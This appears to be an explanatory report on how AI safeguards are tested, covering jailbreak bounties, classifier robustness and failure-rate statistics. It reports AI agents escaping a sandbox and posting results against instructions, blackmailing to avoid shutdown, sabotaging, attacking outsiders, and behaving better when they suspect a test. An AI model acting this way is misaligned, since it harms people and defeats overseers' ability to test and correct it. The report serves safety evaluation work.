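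For some harms, the law prevents realistic testing. In the United States it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material even to test a safeguard, so developers either test substitute concepts or skip testing, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. In one experiment with substitutes, the researchers trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses. The models could still produce that combination. This suggests that removing abuse images from training data may not stop a model from generating them, because it might combine elements of harmless pictures. Researchers cannot legally check this directly, and the law enforcement agencies that can may lack the money or expertise.

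When developers make a test hard on purpose, a safeguard that passes should cope easily with real situations that are easier versions of the test. But a set of very difficult single messages may not be hard in the same way as a six-hour conversation, so passing it may not show that the safeguard would hold up through one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that differences between testing and deployment pose less risk because Claude Opus 4.6 is continuous with earlier models. Experience with similar models is useful evidence, but less so when a new model works in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. During one exercise, it spent an hour finding a way out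 and then posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in the company's chat system. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such failures, and the company paused access to the model until it had built new tests.

### What happens when developers train to the test

A developer can also make a test less representative by training the model on situations like those in it. The score improves, but the improvement may not extend much further. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong: blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of runs, on average.

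The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

They then tried training on conversations that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to decide whether to do something wrong itself. These conversations produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text.

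The two methods looked equally good on the three dilemmas, but they differed on a separate automated audit that covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on close copies risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

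Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the close copies, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

Other broad training also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Good behaviour in chat had not carried over to agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations produced a small but significant improvement, even though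 none of the conversations required them.

The same company wrote the training material, the dilemmas and the audit, and the experiments mostly used its small and medium-sized models. The researchers also compared many training sets by their scores on the dilemmas, which gradually makes even an unseen test less independent, so the audit result is more important than the fall to 1%. The broader training did not fully solve the problem either. In simulations in the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still finding harmful behaviour by agents, in models from several developers.

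Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on some narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one known jailbreak, when fixing that problem is all the developer wants. They object to doing so when the test is a proxy for a much wider failure.

### Whether the tested system is the one people use

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, filters, instructions, tools and settings, and may not apply to a product that combines them differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of the AISI exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on general-release models were off. Testers have good reasons to examine a model this way, but nine in 43 is not an estimate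 of how often a public product would take such actions.

Less obvious test settings matter too. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a larger test of 100 simulated hacking exercises. The models could not summarise their work and continue, although they often do this in long real tasks. As a result, Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of space in its context window in 153 of 200 runs. It attacked an outsider in 8% of runs, and the researchers think the rate could have been higher if it had been able to continue.

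Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a test environment can distort a result. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies, then compared the rates with those in real conversations with the newer model after its release.

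Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To check whether the errors arose because users had started asking for different things, the researchers repeated the process with GPT-5.4 using conversations from its own release. They found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the product. With a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to copy because their results often depend on things outside the conversation.

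One remedy is to test the finished product through the same website or app that customers use. The shop's owners can do this in an afternoon, and probably should. But a developer testing for dangerous abilities may need to remove the filters or work in isolation, and even a result from the finished product applies only until the company changes that product.

### Whether the model behaves the same when tested

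The results of AISI's 100 exercises seem encouraging for Anthropic's newer models. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a record of its earlier failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

But the newer models also wrote much more often in their step-by-step reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs.

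Anthropic's newer models may have attacked less often in AISI's exercises because Anthropic made them less willing to attack strangers. Or they may be just as willing, but better at recognising a test and more likely to hold back when they do. In that case, they might attack more often on a customer's real network, where nothing suggests a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the decrease to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

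Replays of the original incident partly support the second explanation. The researchers read the records and found that models that suspected they were in an alignment test generally did not attack, which they think may partly explain Opus 5.5's good result. But a more careful model might both think harder about the purpose of an exercise and be less willing to harm people, in which case the suspicion would not be the cause of the good behaviour.

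To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change how strongly a model suspects a test while keeping the model and the task the same. They could prepare two versions of each exercise, identical except for the clues that it is a test. If Opus 5 attacked in about 1% of runs with and without the clues, the improvement would probably be real. If its rate rose towards 60% without them, recognizing the test would explain most of the improvement. The researchers could also tell Mythos 5 that it was in an alignment test. If its rate fell from 60% to almost zero, that would show that recognizing a test can be enough to produce scores like those of the newer models, but not that it caused those models' scores.

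The clues are hard to remove because nobody has a full list of them and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations as significant and "not always verbalized". When AISI asked the model afterwards what an exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could try to suppress the part associated with being tested, but they would have to show that they had not changed anything else.

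A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that concludes the people it encounters are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real life. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. Its behaviour on a real network is therefore hard to predict from these runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attack activity from Astra than from the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so the decline among Anthropic's newer models does not extend to OpenAI's.

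Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Models sometimes describe their surroundings this way in real use too. Mythos 5 did so while attacking a real person, and OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested.

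If a model cannot tell tests from real use, it will be equally suspicious in both, and its good behaviour should carry over. Testers should therefore compare how often a model suspects a test in each setting. Williams and colleagues found that their tests built from real conversations raised suspicion about as often as ordinary use, while traditional tests raised it far more. Suspicion may also be most common in important tests. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, with the highest rates in scenarios such as resisting shutdown, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI found that this sort of reasoning increased while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable, so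 better models may be harder to test.

### Remedies and their limits

Kutasov and colleagues could distinguish narrow training from broad training because they had a held-out test, one that the developer does not use in training. Such a test becomes a little less independent each time a team adjusts a model to improve its score. Publishing the test can also make it less reliable, because later models may learn about it from the internet. The researchers chose models whose initial training predated Anthropic's post about the dilemmas, so that the models could not have read about them.

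Williams and colleagues evaluated a method that builds tests from real user traffic, analysing about 1.3 million conversations across four GPT-5 releases. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

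The method also covers only the traffic that goes into it. The main study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. A misuse that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among 1.3 million. Outsiders rarely have such private records, though a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions. A company launching a new kind of product has no past traffic to use.

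Even when a sample is representative, the overall success rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the shop's owners collect 5,000 dangerous requests, of which 4,900 are in English and 100 in Portuguese. The filter blocks 4,880 of the English requests and 70 of the Portuguese ones, so it blocks 99% overall but only 70% of those in Portuguese. If the shop then opened a branch in Lisbon and half the dangerous requests came in Portuguese, the overall rate would fall to about 85% without any change to the filter.

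The owners can look for such gaps by deciding in advance how many requests to test in each language, at each conversation length and in each version of the product. They can still calculate an overall average by weighting the result for each situation by how common that situation is in real use. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten languages, three conversation lengths and four versions of the product make 120 combinations, and testing 100 requests for each would mean writing and checking 12,000 requests.

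They could also publish the worst group's result beside the average, so that customers see the 70% as well as the 99%. This is probably the easiest improvement, but small samples produce misleading results. If a filter blocked 95% of requests in each of 20 languages, and the owners tested ten requests per language, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one language scored 80% or lower by luck. Publishing a real weakness could also show attackers which language to use, so the owners might want to fix it first.

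Worst-group figures cover only the groups somebody thought to measure. If the filter fails mainly in Portuguese conversations of more than 50 messages, its overall scores for Portuguese and for long conversations might both look acceptable.

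## Testing safeguards against people who try to defeat them

A gap in a filter matters more when somebody is looking for it. If the cleaning shop's filter misses one dangerous request in 20, most customers will never run into the gap. But a person who wants to make a poisonous gas can keep changing the question until one version gets through, then reuse that version. Researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who watches how a safeguard responds and changes approach.

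### Why a fixed test says little about an attacker

The shop's 5% attack success rate came from a fixed list of 200 requests. It is a fair estimate of the chance that a careless customer gets a dangerous answer, if the customer's question resembles a random item on the list, but it is at best an adaptive attacker's chance of succeeding on the first try. If the owners fix the ten failures, the attack success rate on the list falls to 0%, but an attacker can still try requests that aren't on it.

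*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method of training input and output classifiers on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The researchers tested a version for chemical weapons on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. No single automated jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers would also resist universal jailbreaks. But when Anthropic later invited the public to attack classifiers for the same subject, four people got answers to every question they were set. The two versions may have differed somewhat, but the people who succeeded where the prepared attempts had failed could see each refusal and try again.

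Replaying old attacks has the same weakness, even when skilled people wrote them. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their red-teamers' prompts against an improved set of classifiers, and fewer got through than before. They warned that this result might not be representative, because the red-teamers hadn't written those prompts to defeat the new classifiers.

Fixed tests can still reveal a poor safeguard with little effort. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Failing against these techniques shows that a model's safeguards are weak, but a model that passes might still fail against a less common technique, which a determined attacker would try next.

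### Measuring the effort an attack takes

A patient attacker may eventually get through almost any safeguard, so red teams often report how much effort it took to succeed as well as how often attacks succeeded. They may measure effort by hours of work, skill required or money spent. Both measures are necessary because a jailbreak that takes a minute to try and works one time in 20 is a different problem from one that takes a specialist 50 hours to develop and then works every time.

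In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers defeated the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not defeat those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, the test gives only a minimum cost, because the actual cost is unknown until someone succeeds.

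Some developers are also trying to score individual jailbreaks. In mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale. As SecurityBrief UK describes it, assessors score what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond public sources, how many tasks it works on, how much skill or effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. They then add up the four scores. This is simple, but a rare and very dangerous jailbreak could score the same as an easy one of limited use. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

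### The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the fullest record of people trying to defeat one kind of safeguard. For its first study, it worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. Those invited included university professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and about 183 actively participated. Each participant tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make a Claude model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would have given.

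Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is close to the bottom of that range. The researchers say their estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their time.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant's combined reports answered more than six.

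One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how they had installed the classifiers. The fault let up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the text. They did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a fault in any part of the system.

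The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, so the grading probably overstated how useful many of the passing answers were. This counts in the classifiers' favor, but it also means that participants spent some of those 4,720 hours beating the grader instead of the safeguard. The classifiers would also have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make the product close to unusable.

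Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions, using different classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got the model to answer all eight. The fastest needed an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their jailbreaks did not automatically work on every question. Each of the four needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question, and at least three hours of active work on the last.

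The answers that passed were also worse than those from a model without safeguards, scoring about 70% as high on average across the eight questions, though they scored slightly higher on one. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so someone who kept working might have got a better one.

Anthropic attached three caveats to these results. First, it planned to deploy different, possibly weaker classifiers. Second, a real attacker might need answers to easier questions. In the first study, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Third, attackers learn, and few people had practised against classifiers of this kind in early 2025 because few models had them. Anthropic expected both attackers and defenders to improve, and did not predict which would improve faster.

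Much more data was available by January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems, again by paying people to attack them. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
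|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The production version also refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so Anthropic achieved this resistance without blocking a large share of customers' requests, unlike in the first study. But the last two rows don't clearly show that the production version is stronger than the two-stage one. If it were no stronger, testers would still have found at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

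The systems rank differently by the hours it took to find a jailbreak. The four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions on the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one on the single new classifier took 100 hours. On the production version, the only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours, slightly less than the average of 33 on the two-stage version. With so few successes, one talented or lucky person can change the order. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

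Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version but, according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### From failed attacks to a claim of robustness

When skilled people try for thousands of hours to defeat a safeguard and fail, as in these results, we can only infer that it is robust if they were at least as skilled, motivated and well informed as the real attackers. They must also have attacked the system that customers use, and kept at it for long enough.

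Anthropic worries mainly about people with a basic scientific education, and most of its testers were probably better at jailbreaking than such a person would be. The testers therefore seem skilled enough to represent an amateur working alone. But an amateur can also copy a jailbreak that a specialist has published, and to cover that case the testers would need to match the specialist's skill. The footnote about the two-stage version shows that a bounty can miss what better-equipped specialists find.

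Motivation is harder to judge. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first study, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Its later bounty pays up to $26,000, which Anthropic calculates as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. Only people who succeed earn that rate, so someone who expects to fail has little reason to start. The first study also paid the full amount for half the detail, so participants had no financial reason to look for anything better. A person planning an attack would have other motives, and a criminal might find a buyer who pays more than Anthropic. Anthropic says it will watch black markets for signs of this.

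People who find a jailbreak outside a bounty may also keep quiet about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they discover. If so, a company that has received no reports has weaker evidence that its safeguards work than it might think, even if its bounty stays open after release.

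The testers had more information than a real attacker would. In the first study, Anthropic described the design of the safeguards to them and told them which answers had passed. A real attacker without scientific training might not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and so would not know when to stop. Of the five conditions, Anthropic's studies meet this one most clearly.

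The 2025 tests were weakest on the requirement to test the same system that is deployed. The first study tested classifiers that were not commercially viable, and the public challenge tested ones that Anthropic did not deploy. The 2026 study largely closed this gap because its testers attacked a version built for real traffic, but they still did so through eight chosen questions in a chat. Sharma and colleagues had already acknowledged that results from a chatbot with preset questions might not carry over to other uses.

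The total number of hours is a poor guide to whether the testers had enough time. The 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each, while the fastest winner in the public challenge needed 33. Some people in the first study must have worked much longer than average, and the two sets of classifiers were different, but many participants may have stopped before success became likely. A hundred people who each spend ten hours will mostly repeat the same early work, so they are no substitute for one person who spends a thousand hours. Studies would be more informative if they reported how many people worked for at least 10, 50 and 100 hours, and how many in each group succeeded.

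Software also makes it harder to measure an attacker's effort in hours. Testers of the production version made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so programs probably sent many of them. An hour of work with good tools may achieve as much as many hours without them, and the tools keep improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need far less time than Anthropic's testers did.

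In about 1,700 hours of testing the production version, people recruited through a bounty and given detailed feedback on their answers found only one high-risk jailbreak, and it did not get answers to all eight questions. This is useful to know, especially since Anthropic reported in 2025 that anyone could go online and find effective universal jailbreaks for most AI models. The result is evidence that the classifiers can resist attackers like these, but it does not establish how they would fare against a well-equipped team that kept its methods secret.

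### How the record has changed over time

Defences that looked strong have often failed. Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work, and in further testing they found two classes of attack that evaded Anthropic's previous classifiers.

The best public figures on how much effort experts need to defeat safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute tested how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took ten minutes, because the expert could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

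This fortyfold increase comes from only two models, which the institute does not name. The institute chose biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and found much less progress elsewhere. Some recent models could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and the same model was often much easier to break on other subjects. Models with published weights had improved least. It would therefore be misleading for a company to present the seven-hour figure as typical of the industry.

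The institute had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. In Anthropic's public challenge, by contrast, successful jailbreaks usually made the answers worse. Developers can't rely on that loss of quality as a second line of defence, because a better jailbreak may avoid it.

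Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" to mean giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. In 2025 they estimated, from developers' own figures, that such attacks succeed within ten tries about 50% of the time. That would be about 7% per try if every try had the same independent chance of success. They also cite a crowdsourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

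More recent figures vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with biological weapons, the chance is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. At those rates, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would be about 25% for Astra and 47% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and similar attempts may all fail for the same reason. In a public contest that Gray Swan held that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant.

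These numbers can't simply extend the 2025 series because they cover different attacks and forbidden requests. A fall from 7% to 3% would not show that safeguards had become twice as good. Gray Swan also draws the attacks for its tests from its public contests, where people compete for prizes. This keeps the attacks realistic, but a new model may face attacks that people developed against older ones, so it could score better than it would against someone who had studied it.

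Some specialists have nevertheless become more hopeful. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on resistance to attacks for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending AI against people who want to cause the most harm. FAR.AI's July results give some grounds for both hope and pessimism, since two of the four models withstood the attacks, while attacks on the other two succeeded for less than the price of a cheap phone.

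The strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much work the company puts into them. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that a weaker filter cannot. Developers therefore have to test each new model's resistance directly, even if its predecessor held up well.

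## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Even if the cleaning shop's filter blocks every dangerous request in a test, it may still fail sometimes. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 5,000 has about an 82% chance of blocking all 1,000 in a test. The owners can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a test with no failures.

### What a clean test rules out

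The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the filter will meet, which is often untrue, and that each has the same independent chance p of getting through. The chance that the filter blocks one request is then 1 − p, and the chance that it blocks all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The owners look for the value of p that would make a clean test only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

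Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/10,000, or 300 failures in a million harmful requests. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. The owners would need three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit from 300 to about 474 in a million.

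The limit also rises if testers miss failures. If the shop's grader recognises only half of the dangerous answers, 10,000 apparently clean tests rule out only failure rates above 600 in a million.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI allowed for this when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Using the rule of three, they could have ruled out rates above about four in a million. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. They could therefore rule out only rates above about 29 in a million, nearly seven times as high.

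### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

A low failure rate per request protects people much less when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a filter that passed all 10,000 of its tests could have a failure rate of 0.03%, which would give an attacker who tried 1,000 times about a one-in-four chance.

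The formula also shows why it helps to limit the number of attempts. If the shop suspended an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per try would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the suspension. But the attacker could open more accounts, so the owners would have to count attempts per person, which is difficult.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and this can change the answer a great deal. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attacker has a 1% chance on every try, or that one attacker in 100 has a jailbreak that always works and the others have no chance. After 100 tries each, about 63% of the attackers would have succeeded in the first case and only 1% in the second.

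A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful question 999 times and answer it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five small models with public weights 313 harmful questions, without using any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when asked each question 10,000 times.

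The other 26% of the questions never produced a harmful answer, so the risk varied greatly between questions. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. Testing each question only once would not have revealed this difference. These are small models without the separate classifiers that protect the leading commercial models, so the percentages may not apply to those products.

### When tests resemble one another

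The rule of three counts independent tests. If the shop's owners write one dangerous question and rephrase it 10,000 times, they learn a lot about that question and very little about others. Statisticians call this clustering, and they correct for it by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

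Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two tests in the same cluster. A correlation of 0 means the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another, and a correlation of 1 means all the tests in a cluster pass or fail together.

The 10,000 jailbreak prompts in Anthropic's 2025 test came from only 25 questions, or 400 per question if they were evenly divided. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be 10,000 / (1 + 399 × 0.1), or about 244. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish the per-question results needed to calculate the true value. The table shows how much the effective sample size depends on the correlation.

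| Assumed correlation | Effective number of tests | Highest plausible failure rate if every test were clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | about 244 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | about 50 | 6% |
| 1 | 25 | 11% |

The last column applies only to tests with no failures, and about 30 of the prompts in Anthropic's test got through. For a test with some failures, the equivalent is a range around the measured rate. If all 10,000 prompts had been independent, the 95% range around the 0.3% failure rate would be about 0.2% to 0.4%. With an effective sample of 244, the upper end would be roughly 2%.

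Adding more jailbreaks would barely have helped, because at a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of variations on 25 questions is equivalent to at most 250 independent tests. Writing 1,000 questions with ten variations each would also produce 10,000 items, but these would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent tests. However, writing 1,000 realistic questions about biological weapons takes expert time and creates a dangerous document. The formula also overstates the number of independent tests because it ignores a second kind of clustering, which arises because the same jailbreaks recur across all 25 questions.

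Failures can also cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Two other models each had a problem on which a single value accounted for most of their failures (86% and 81%). A test that left out 2/7 would have made gpt-oss-20b look more than five times as reliable on the juggling problem as it was. These were arithmetic mistakes, not safeguard failures, but a filter could plausibly have similar blind spots.

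### Why three layers may be little better than one

Bengio and colleagues compare layered safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. Suppose a chatbot has refusal training, an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

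Now suppose that all three layers share a weakness that lets 2% of attacks through, perhaps because the developer trained them on similar examples. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so its test results look the same as before. But slightly more than 2% of attacks now get past all three layers, about 20 times as many as before. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would still let about 2% through.

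To measure this dependence, testers can send the same attacks to every layer, including attacks that another layer has already blocked, and record each layer's decision separately. Testing the output filter requires an answer, so they may have to supply one from a model without safeguards. If the layers were independent, about ten of 10,000 attacks would get past all three, so a count of 200 would show that the layers share a weakness. Testers can also check whether one layer does worse on the attacks that another has missed. An output filter that misses 10% of all attacks but 40% of those that got past the input filter adds much less protection than its overall miss rate suggests.

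Computer engineers met the same problem decades ago. They hoped to make very reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives an example with three versions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. If the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without the assumption of independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

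Experiments have not supported the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had worked separately, but they could still find the same parts of the problem difficult.

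Butler and Finelli's main objection is that nobody can confirm independence by testing when the required failure rate is extremely low. Suppose single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure, although such failures would be about a thousand times as common as independence implies. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly. Testing would quickly show an AI developer that its layers let through 2%, but a developer who multiplied the miss rates of three layers that each miss one in 1,000, and so claimed one in a billion, would have no practical way to check that the multiplication was valid.

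### The limits found in aviation and driving

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether testing could show that flight software was safe enough for an aircraft. They used a typical requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

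One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In data from one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. But Butler and Finelli calculated that meeting the requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, this time ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

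*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion the same year and explained why testing has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

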